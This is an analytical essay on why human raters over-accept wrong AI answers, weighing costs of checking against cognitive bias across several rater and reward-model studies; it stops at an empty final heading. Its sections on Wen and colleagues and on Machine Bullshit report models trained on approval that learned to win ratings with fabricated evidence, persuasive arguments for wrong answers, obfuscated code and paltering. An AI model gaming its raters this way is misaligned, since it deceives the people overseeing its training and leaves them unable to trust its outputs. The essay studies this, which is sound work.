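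Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That would follow if participants had known this. But in Study 2, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would gain 4.7 cents on average by answering, so she should answer. The participants' mistake was to believe the AI, and paying them for accuracy gave them no information about how accurate it was.

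She may have believed it because its answers were fluent, which would support the bias account. She may also have found chatbots reliable on other questions. The belief had some basis, since the researchers found that several newer models often answered five of the six questions correctly.

People can also overlook a payment. In Study 2, participants read the payment rule once at the start, and the rule barely changed how often people with AI declined to answer. In Study 3, a reminder accompanied every question, and the share of declined answers rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers also stopped asking about confidence in Study 3, so the reminder may not be the only reason for the increase.

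Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined payment with feedback. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is wrong and the right one takes some thought. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Accuracy was 45.8% without AI, 71.0% on puzzles where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

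Shaw and Nave's third experiment added a payment for each puzzle and told participants after each one how they had done. Wrong advice still made people less accurate, although Shaw and Nave say that payment and feedback may partly reduce surrender. Because the experiment introduced both together, any improvement could be due to either. Feedback could lead people to check more even at the same pay, because it lets them discover that the chatbot makes mistakes. The economic account predicts that people will check more when accuracy pays more, but not that they will catch every error, so the remaining harm doesn't refute it.

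### Paying people to solve the task themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested their model by paying for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's label and confidence level, then either accepted the label or moved to another screen to choose a category themselves. The AI did better than people on ten photographs, worse on ten, and about equally well on ten. The selection rules imply that the AI mislabeled all ten photographs on which it did worse, so accepting those labels was always a mistake.

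There were three payment schemes, with 60 people in each:

| Scheme | Right label accepted from the AI | Right answer after choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | 6p |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or higher | 3p | 3p |

Both bonus schemes halved the pay for accepting a correct label and used the savings to reward people for solving, so neither simply paid more for accuracy.

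The person in the earlier example of the acceptance rule is right 80% of the time on her own and values the effort of solving at 1p. At baseline, she should accept labels that are at least 63% likely to be right. With the flat bonus, accepting earns her at most 3p, while solving is worth 0.8 × 6p − 1p, or 3.8p, so she should never accept. With the targeted bonus, she should solve every photograph on which the AI has low confidence and accept its label on the rest.

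Participants moved in these directions, though not as far as the model predicts. Under the targeted scheme, they accepted 10.1% of labels when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. If they had all been like the person in the example, they would have accepted close to 100% when there was no bonus. The table shows the results for all three groups.

| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
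|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted without solving** | | | |
| All photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI did better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| People did better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| All photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| People did better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **Photographs finished** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Acceptance fell from 50.5% to 13.0% with the flat bonus, but most of this fall was not a reduction in over-acceptance. The fall was largest on photographs where the AI did better than people and accepting its label was a good idea. On photographs where people did better, acceptance fell from 22.1% to 15.4% with the flat bonus and to 13.1% with the targeted bonus.

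The overall acceptance figures also exaggerate the change, because Holstein and colleagues gave the most weight to people who accepted almost everything or almost nothing. A simple average of the acceptance rates for the three kinds of photograph is about 48% for the baseline, 21% for the flat bonus and 33% for the targeted bonus.

The significance tests have a bigger problem. Holstein and colleagues report effect sizes (*d*), the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread between people. With 60 people per group, the *t* value used to test significance should be roughly *d* × √30. A *t* value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

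| Compared with baseline | *d* | Reported *t* | *t* implied by 60 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, flat bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Accuracy, flat bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The reported *t* values for accuracy would require about 7,000 people per group. The statistical weights in each group add up to roughly that number, so the analysis probably used their sum as the number of people. After correcting for this, the fall in acceptance is still convincing, but the differences in overall accuracy could easily be chance. The experiment therefore does not show that the targeted bonus improved decisions or that the flat one made them worse. On the photographs where people did better, the targeted bonus's effect on acceptance is just significant after the same correction (*t*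 of about −2.4), but its effect on accuracy is not (about 1.4).

People who chose to solve a photograph entered the same label as the AI 45.4% of the time with the flat bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% at baseline. Some participants admitted that they chose to solve and then copied the AI's label for the money. One wrote that they would solve a task to receive the bonus even if the AI was correct. But not every match was a copy, since two correct answers to the same photograph will agree, and people who solve more of the photographs that the AI got right will match it more often.

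The acceptance figures understate over-acceptance because they leave out people who click "solve" and then copy the AI's wrong label. A rating platform that paid raters for opening sources could have the same problem, since raters could open a page without reading it and then approve the answer.

### A prize for the most accurate tenth

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment much closer to a rater's correction task. The 2,784 participants each looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, which the researchers had prepared but presented as "according to the AI". Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, for which four of the figures were wrong and three were right.

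Everyone earned £1.95. Half were also told that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75. The offer had no clear effect on accuracy, the share of errors people missed or the share of correct figures they rejected.

The prize was worth only 7.5p on average, less than 4% of the base pay. Participants spent about nine minutes on the tables, so the base pay came to about 21p a minute. At that rate, the prize was worth about 20 seconds of work, or two seconds per table. Even if careful checking raised a participant's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, she would gain only 15p on average, equal to the base pay for about four extra seconds per table. The economic account doesn't predict a visible effect from a prize this small, so the null result is not evidence of bias.

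Sample size doesn't explain this result, because the experiment detected a two-point difference in accuracy from another change. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and the rest only had to mark it. Those who had to type a value made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. This gap disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

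Requiring a correction makes rejecting an answer more work than approving it, so the economic account predicts more over-acceptance. It also predicts fewer false rejections, because someone with only a slight doubt won't bother to look for another value. But the requirement may also have helped people, since anyone looking for the right value has to find the relevant cell of the table and may discover that the AI's figure was right. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the requirement was harmless or slightly useful, and would miss the rise in over-acceptance.

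Participants were worst at catching errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. They caught only 31% of these, so over-acceptance was 69%. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. The seven scored tables contained only four wrong figures, so these rates may partly reflect how confusing particular tables were.

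Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus failed because people were already trying hard. Participants took longer than expected, and some sent messages saying they found the work interesting. If they had already checked as well as they could, no bonus would have helped them find the errors they missed. But the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so a participant with a stronger reason to find the error could have read them again. The experiment did not test whether a larger bonus would have led participants to do so.

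Beck and colleagues also varied how accurate the AI looked at the start. Some people saw three correct figures on the first three screens, and others saw three wrong ones. This made no clear difference to what they did afterwards. On the economic account, people who saw three wrong figures should have checked the next one more closely. They may not have noticed the errors, or they may already have been checking every table fully, as Beck and colleagues believe. If neither is true, they failed to learn from good evidence.

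People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. About 44% of participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Among them, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often.

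The bias account predicts that people who like AI will accept more of its errors, even though their general opinion of AI doesn't change what is in the table in front of them. The economic account can also explain this pattern, if people who like AI expect fewer errors and so see less reason to check. But these attitudes were not randomly assigned, and people who are sceptical of AI may be more careful readers in general.

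### What earlier studies of bonuses found

Studies of bonuses for crowdworkers done long before researchers added AI advice also had mixed results. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, who found that paying for performance improved quality only on tasks where more effort led to better work. This fits expectancy theory, the idea that people try harder only if they believe that effort will improve their performance and that better performance will be rewarded.

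Beck and colleagues list a 2011 study by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen among those that found no effect of performance pay. According to Holstein and colleagues, the study also found that paid people judged more accurately if they were asked to consider how their peers would respond. The prompt cost almost nothing, and its effect suggests that people sometimes need a reason to think about a question in a particular way more than a larger reward.

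In 1995, Dan Stone and David Ziebart found that people paid for performance took longer, looked at more information and chose more accurately than people whose payments were random. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments published by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 2000, in which people held accountable for their accuracy followed an automated aid's wrong advice less often. Accountability can matter more to a rater than a few cents, because she might have to explain a mistake to someone who decides whether she stays on the project.

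Beck and colleagues cite studies in which higher fixed pay didn't consistently improve the quality of labels. This fits the economic account, because a rater who receives the higher fee whether or not she checks earns nothing more by checking. A higher fee could still help if she feared losing a well-paid job, but that fear is unlikely in a twenty-minute experiment.

Few experiments on AI advice were designed to answer this question. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI, covering work up to November 2023. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amount they paid. Twelve discussed how incentives might have affected their results, and only a few of those deliberately varied the incentives. The bonuses were often small, such as 5 cents gained for a right prediction and 2 cents lost for a wrong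 one.

In that example, getting a prediction right instead of wrong was worth 7 cents. If the AI was wrong 20% of the time and checking caught every error, each check was worth 1.4 cents on average, which is what someone paid $10 an hour earns in five seconds. A participant who accepted the AI's advice without checking may have been biased, but she was also doing what the payment encouraged. The same doubt applies to any finding of overreliance from a study that paid a flat fee and didn't measure how much work a check took.

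### How a time limit changes a sensible person's choices

A shorter time limit can raise over-acceptance even among people who have no bias and don't mind effort. Suppose a participant has 30 photographs to label. Accepting the AI's label takes her 5 seconds, and working out the label herself takes 15. The AI is right half the time, she is right 80% of the time, and every right answer earns the same. She should work out as many labels herself as she can while leaving enough time to accept the AI's labels for the rest.

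| Time for 30 photographs | Solves | Accepts | Over-acceptance if she picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 5 | 25 | 83% |

In ten minutes she can solve all 30 photographs, but in five she can solve only 15. Accepting all 30 labels would take 150 of the 300 seconds, and each photograph she solves instead takes 10 seconds more.

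The bias account also predicts more over-acceptance under time pressure, because people fall back on fast, automatic thinking. But the accounts make different predictions about which answers people check. A sensible person uses her limited time to check the answers most likely to be wrong, so she should over-accept less than the last column shows. Someone who follows the AI out of habit should accept right and wrong answers at similar rates.

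The baseline group in Holstein and colleagues' experiment supports the economic account. With no bonus for solving and an average of ten seconds per photograph, participants accepted 73.4% of labels where the AI did better and 22.1% where people did better. The confidence ratings helped them, and some of the AI's mistakes were probably obvious at a glance. A rater reading a chatbot's answer often has neither advantage, because most answers come without a confidence rating and a wrong date looks like a right one.

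The five-minute limit was the same in every group, so the experiment can't show how much acceptance the limit caused. Shaw and Nave did vary time pressure in their second experiment. Correct advice made up for some of the accuracy that people lost under time pressure. Wrong advice made them less accurate with or without time pressure, so lack of time can't fully explain why they followed it.

Beck and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, which found that people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion. The researchers describe this as anchoring, but people may need time to think before they move away from a suggestion. If so, more time would reduce over-acceptance, whether we call the cause a bias or a sensible response to limited time.

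Raters often face a different kind of time limit from the one in these experiments. In Holstein and colleagues' task, a participant could save five seconds on an easy photograph and use them on a hard one. A rater with five minutes per task can't carry time over to the next, so a long answer with many claims gets no more checking time than a short one. On some projects she also loses money if she takes too long, because the extra time is unpaid or the task expires. None of these experiments imposed that penalty, so they may understate how much a tight limit affects raters. However, participants in a short experiment had little time to learn which errors were common, while a rater who has worked on the same project for weeks may know where to look.

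### Why a bonus may have no effect

In the rule for when to check (*e* × *d* × *G* > *c*), a bonus raises only *G*, what the rater gains by finding an error. A bonus can fail to reduce over-acceptance because the increase is too small, because she couldn't find the error however hard she looked, or because she believes errors are very rare. It can also fail because she is biased and accepts the answer even though she could find the error and knows that checking would be worth the effort.

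The rarer errors are, the larger the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile, as in the piece-rate example. In the emissions task, suppose that another 30 seconds of checking cost a participant about 10.5p and found 80% of errors. If four figures in seven are wrong, as on the scored tables, checking pays if she earns more than 23p for each error she catches. If only 5% are wrong, she must earn more than £2.63 per error. A bonus that is more than enough in an experiment with many errors could therefore be far too small on a rating project where the AI is usually right.

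To find out why a bonus failed, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups who judge the same wrong answers, mixed in with right ones. The first group would get no bonus. The second would get a bonus well above the cost of checking. The third would get the same bonus and also learn how often the AI is wrong. The fourth would get the bonus and learn which answers contain an error, but not what the error is, and would have to find it. Each cause predicts a different pattern of over-acceptance compared with the first group:

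| Main cause of over-acceptance | Large bonus | Large bonus, error rate known | Large bonus, told there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking didn't pay | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| People can't find the errors | Little change | Little change | People still can't find them |
| People think errors are very rare | Little change | Falls | People find them |
| Bias | Little change | Little change | People find them |

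In practice, over-acceptance will have several causes at once, so the size of each fall matters more than whether there is one. For example, a large bonus might lower over-acceptance from 70% to 50%, and also telling raters the error rate might lower it to 40%. If raters who know that an answer contains an error still miss it 15% of the time, bias could account for at most 25 of the original 70 percentage points. Some of those 25 points could still be due to effort, because people look harder when they are certain there is an error to find.

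The bonus has to be large enough for this to work, so researchers would need to measure the cost of a check separately, for example with the bidding procedure from the maze studies. They would also have to make sure participants understood the payment. Kaur and colleagues found that only five of the 97 studies discussed how they had explained the pay to participants. Several bonus sizes would also help. If over-acceptance is still falling between the two largest bonuses, a bigger one might reduce it further, but if it has levelled off well above the rate in the fourth group, more money is unlikely to help.

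Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments come closest to this design. They randomised incentives that were large compared with the fee, and they included groups without AI, which showed how well people could do alone. But no group knew how often the AI was wrong. If such a group had declined questions as often as people without AI did, then a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy would have caused most of the remaining wrong answers. It would have been very hard to explain on the economic account if the group had instead kept giving the AI's answers and losing 10 cents each time.

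## Is a fluent answer good evidence of a correct one?

A rater who doesn't check an answer still has to give a verdict, so she judges by whether the text reads smoothly, sounds confident and is well laid out. On the economic account, this is sensible only if these features go with correctness about as often as she believes. If they don't, and raters trust them anyway, the bias account becomes more plausible. But having a false belief about polished answers is different from making a bad decision, and over-acceptance rates alone can't distinguish the two.

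### Why people trust text that reads easily

Psychologists call the feeling that a statement is easy to take in "processing fluency". *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which people were more likely to believe a statement if they had seen it before, if it rhymed, or if it stood out more sharply from the background. For example, more people judged "Osorno is in Chile" to be true when it was printed in darker type, although the type has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

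Reber and Unkelbach argue that statements that are easy to process are more likely to be true. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. That familiarity makes it easier to process. True statements also fit together, and coherent text is easier to process. Experimenters usually choose statements so that familiar ones are true no more often than unfamiliar ones, and then count trust in familiarity as an error.

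Their formula is less useful to a rater because it assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The chance that an easy statement is true is then just the share of true statements among those a person has come across. If most of them are true, she will usually be right to believe the easy ones, but she would be right just as often if she picked statements to believe at random. To pick out errors, a rater needs a feature that is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

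Clear writing can be evidence that an answer is correct. People who know a subject tend to explain it in a sensible order and use its terms correctly, while a muddled explanation often comes from someone who is guessing. A weak model's mistakes can show in its writing too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model that argued at length for answer A and then concluded that the answer was B. The rater noticed the contradiction, which didn't require knowing the subject.

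### How much polish should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount:

odds that a polished answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that are polished ÷ share of wrong answers that are polished)

Suppose 80% of answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are polished, the last term is 90/30, or 3. The odds that a polished answer is right are then 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The table keeps the 80% fixed and varies only the percentages of right and wrong answers that are polished.

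| Right answers that are polished | Wrong answers that are polished | Chance that a polished answer is right | Chance that a clumsy answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 95% | 80% | 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 78% | 98% |

In the third row, right and wrong answers are equally polished, so polish should not change her confidence. In the last row, polish should make her slightly less confident.

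A better model may also be right more often. If 95% of its answers are right and all of them are polished, a rater who says polished answers are nearly always right is correct, but she can't use polish to find the 5% that are wrong.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows the same dependence in AI judges that compare answers about images. In the study, these judges leaned towards the more informative answer. They were right more than 65% of the time when that preference was misleading in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half.

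### Assertive answers with more errors and fewer complaints

The clearest early evidence that tone affects ratings comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers carefully themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

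| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked an error | Researchers found an error | Most the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the first figure divided by the second. This assumes that every mark fell on a real error and that the researchers' subset was typical. Under those generous assumptions, over-acceptance was at least 43% for cautious answers and 91% for assertive ones.

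Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. However, the researchers' percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also concede that their own judgments aren't strictly unbiased. The safer conclusion is that the assertive answers were no more accurate than the cautious ones, although crowdworkers treated them as if they were.

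The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Few can have looked up much. The economic account explains that, but not why tone affected their ratings. A rater who skips the search and knows that tone is uninformative would mark errors in cautious and assertive answers at the same rate. Either the crowdworkers believed that confident text is more often true, or confident wording made errors harder to notice.

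A third possibility is that raters form one general impression of an answer and let it affect every box on the form, as crowdworkers seem to have done in an attention check in the same study. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A separate group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, which fell sharply when an answer refused the request but much less when it contained a factual error.

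### Length, layout and citations

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with answer length until the answers became repetitive. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence helped people judge its accuracy and tell right answers from wrong ones. Tone can therefore be a useful sign of correctness if developers make it reflect how likely an answer is to be right.

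Much of the newer evidence comes from "arenas", websites where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. These voters aren't paid per vote, so a rater's contract can't explain their preferences, but they also earn nothing for checking carefully. *SciArena* (2025) compares how strongly answer length affected votes on several sites. The length coefficient was 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a general site, 0.33 on Search Arena, where the models search the web, and 0.14 on SciArena itself, which covers questions about scientific literature.

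Preferring a longer answer isn't always a mistake, since it may contain more of what the voter wanted. Citations are a better test of voters' judgment because a citation either supports the claim or doesn't. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) won votes almost as well as supporting ones (0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in literature reviews, where the answer with more references usually won even if it barely discussed them.

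Other results are more favourable to the voters. SciArena's voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Length had an estimated effect of 21.4% on an answer's win rate, while differences in content, as the researchers measured them, had no significant effect.

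The effort of checking may explain part of this disagreement. A voter can see that a reference is missing by scrolling down the page, but has to open and read a real source to discover that it is irrelevant. SciArena's voters may also have known the literature well enough to recognise a badly chosen paper. If so, people use signs that are quick to check and neglect those that take work, as the economic account predicts. Still, the number of citations is a poor substitute for reading the sources, and Search Arena's voters gave it a lot of weight.

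There is less evidence on layout. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of the five AI judges tested chose the version formatted with headings and lists 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who looked at 30 pairs chose it 57% of the time, but that sample is too small to show that people have a preference.

### Raters who checked and were misled more often

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Raters judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

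Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts. The 35 question raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. The 10 programming raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident right one. Wen and colleagues had also dropped recruits who performed very badly during practice, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

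The researchers trained two versions of the question model, one with a reward model built on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded any solution that passed two very simple tests, because raters in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Over-acceptance, before → after training | Wrong verdicts, before → after training |
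|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more correct. In the first row, more than half of the raters' verdicts on the trained model's work were wrong, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

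Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before, so less effort doesn't explain the rise in over-acceptance. On questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the formula over-acceptance = 1 − *q* × *d*, the share of answers they checked (*q*) hardly changed, so the share of errors that a check found (*d*) must have fallen.

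In the examples, a wrong program from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but some wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the rater's tests. One of these had tangled code that made the fault harder to find by reading, though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program for the same problem. When the task was answering questions, the trained model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

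Raters also could not fully check the questions within the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Raters could search for a relevant paragraph, but otherwise they had to judge the argument, and the training had improved the arguments for wrong answers.

The programming raters didn't simply maximise their pay. A rater who thought a verdict had an even chance of being right would have earned $5 on average by claiming full confidence and $3 by claiming 75%. Yet after the model was trained, the increase in wrong programs that raters approved came mainly from approvals at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

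### What a failed replication changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training produced much of this effect. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of examples without enough text to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

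They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original's had stayed near 50%. They tested only the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the human ratings. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

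This criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training on approval produces such large effects, but it weakens the evidence about raters much less. People with the same time, pay and practice approved about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers, however the arguments came to be persuasive. The programming result may also overstate what normal training would do, because the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

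### How a cue loses its value

When raters rely on fluency as a sign of correctness, training can make it a less reliable sign, even without a faulty experiment. Suppose raters approve polished answers more often than clumsy ones of equal accuracy. The reward model, which predicts their approval, gives polish a higher score, so the language model produces more of it, whether or not the answer is right. Because most right answers were already polished, wrong answers change most, and the ratio in Bayes' rule falls towards 1. Wen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once people start optimising for it.

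The size of this effect depends on what else the model can learn. If it can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise one, training on approval can improve accuracy, as it did with the full stories. Where neither is possible, the model can raise its score only by improving its style. The danger is therefore greatest on material that raters can't check, because their approval is the weakest evidence of correctness there. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correct answers, and when those models were wrong, they misled raters far less often.

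Several studies support parts of this sequence. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers that got the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

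Correcting for one misleading cue can create another. *One Bias After Another* also reports that attempts to remove a reward model's preference for length can leave it favouring short wrong answers over right ones. If raters began to distrust confident text, training on their approval would reward a modest tone, and models would soon give wrong answers in that tone too.

### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken choices

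Suppose three raters approve the same polished answer without checking it. One in five polished answers is wrong, and a check finds 80% of errors and costs each rater 50 cents in time. The raters differ in what they believe and in what they gain by finding an error.

| | Believes this share is wrong | Gain from finding an error | Value of a check as she sees it | Actual value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
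| Ann | 20% | $2 | 32 cents | 32 cents |
| Beth | 8% | $5 | 32 cents | 80 cents |
| Clare | 20% | $5 | 80 cents | 80 cents |

All three raters over-accept answers to the same degree. Ann's beliefs about the answers are accurate and checking isn't worth it for her, so her approval isn't biased, though it may harm the buyer. Clare knows that a check is worth more than it costs, but she approves the answer without one. If 50 cents covers all the effort of checking, her choice can fairly be called a bias, whether the cause is anchoring, fast thinking or something else.

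Beth's decision is sensible given her belief, but the belief is false. Whether she is biased depends on where she got the belief and what she has seen since. If she got the figure of 8% from rating an older model, like the one in the first row of the Bayesian table, and has seen no evidence against it, her belief is out of date rather than biased. If she has seen polished answers fail as often as clumsy ones and still trusts the polished ones more, her belief is biased, even though her decision follows from it.

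Researchers can tell the three apart by asking raters how likely an answer is to be wrong before they approve it, then comparing those estimates with the true error rate. Most experiments on tone and length don't do this. When researchers have asked, people often resemble Beth. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when it gives its usual explanations, and participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz were far too confident in the AI's answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims with the help of retrieved passages or AI explanations averaged over 60% confidence even when they were wrong.

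### Whether raters can correct their beliefs

People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants practised on statements that were obviously true or false, such as "A day has 24 h". For one group, all the practice statements in easy-to-read, high-contrast print were false, and all those in hard-to-read, low-contrast print were true. This group then judged new statements more likely to be true if they were harder to read. The effect carried over to repetition, which also makes statements easier to process but wasn't part of the practice.

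The participants could learn this because they knew which practice statements were true. A rater without feedback learns only about the answers she checks, and if she trusts polish, she checks mostly clumsy answers. Suppose she judges 1,000 answers from the model in the third row of the Bayesian table and checks only the 50 clumsy ones. She finds at most 10 errors and approves 190 polished wrong answers. Since she never learns that those 190 were wrong, nothing she sees contradicts her trust in polish.

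Beth could estimate how often polished answers are wrong by checking some of them. Twenty checks cost her $10 in time and she expects them to return $6.40, so the information seems to cost her $3.60. If she discovers the true error rate, each later check earns her 30 cents more than it costs, and she recovers the $3.60 after 12 tasks. She would find about three errors on average, instead of the one she expected, though a sample of 20 would sometimes mislead her. Still, a rater has a good reason to try this if she will stay on a project for weeks, but not if she expects to leave tomorrow.

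What a rater learns may become outdated. Wen and colleagues' raters didn't know which model had produced an answer, so they couldn't adjust when the arguments for wrong answers improved. A rater has the same problem if her buyer replaces the model without telling her, because nothing on the screen shows that her previously accurate belief is now wrong.

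## What the buyer's contract can and cannot change

Skipping a check can be reasonable for the rater but expensive for the laboratory that buys her ratings. In the invented piece-rate example, a check costs the rater $4 in lost earnings and finds an error 8% of the time. Suppose each wrong answer she approves costs the laboratory $100, because its model learns to give more answers like that one. The check is then worth $8 to the laboratory, and both would gain if it paid her $5 to do it. But the laboratory sees only her verdict and can't tell from it whether she checked. If it pays $5 more for every task, she can take the money and approve the answer unchecked.

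Economists call it moral hazard when one party chooses how much effort to make and the other pays for that effort but cannot see it. Those who blame the terms of work for over-acceptance point out that the buyer chose the pay, the time cap and the share of tasks to audit. Buyers can also change the terms quickly. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that contractors on a Mercor project paying $21 an hour learned in November 2025 that it was ending, and were soon offered work on a new one at $16.

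Raters have some responsibility too. A rater who agreed to check every claim, and had enough paid time to do it, breaks the agreement if she skips a check. But if a check takes longer than the paid time limit allows, she can keep the agreement only by working unpaid.

Over-acceptance doesn't always mean the contract is bad for the buyer. If a missed error cost the laboratory only $20, the check would be worth $1.60, and the laboratory would lose money by paying $4 or more for it.

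### How the moral-hazard model works

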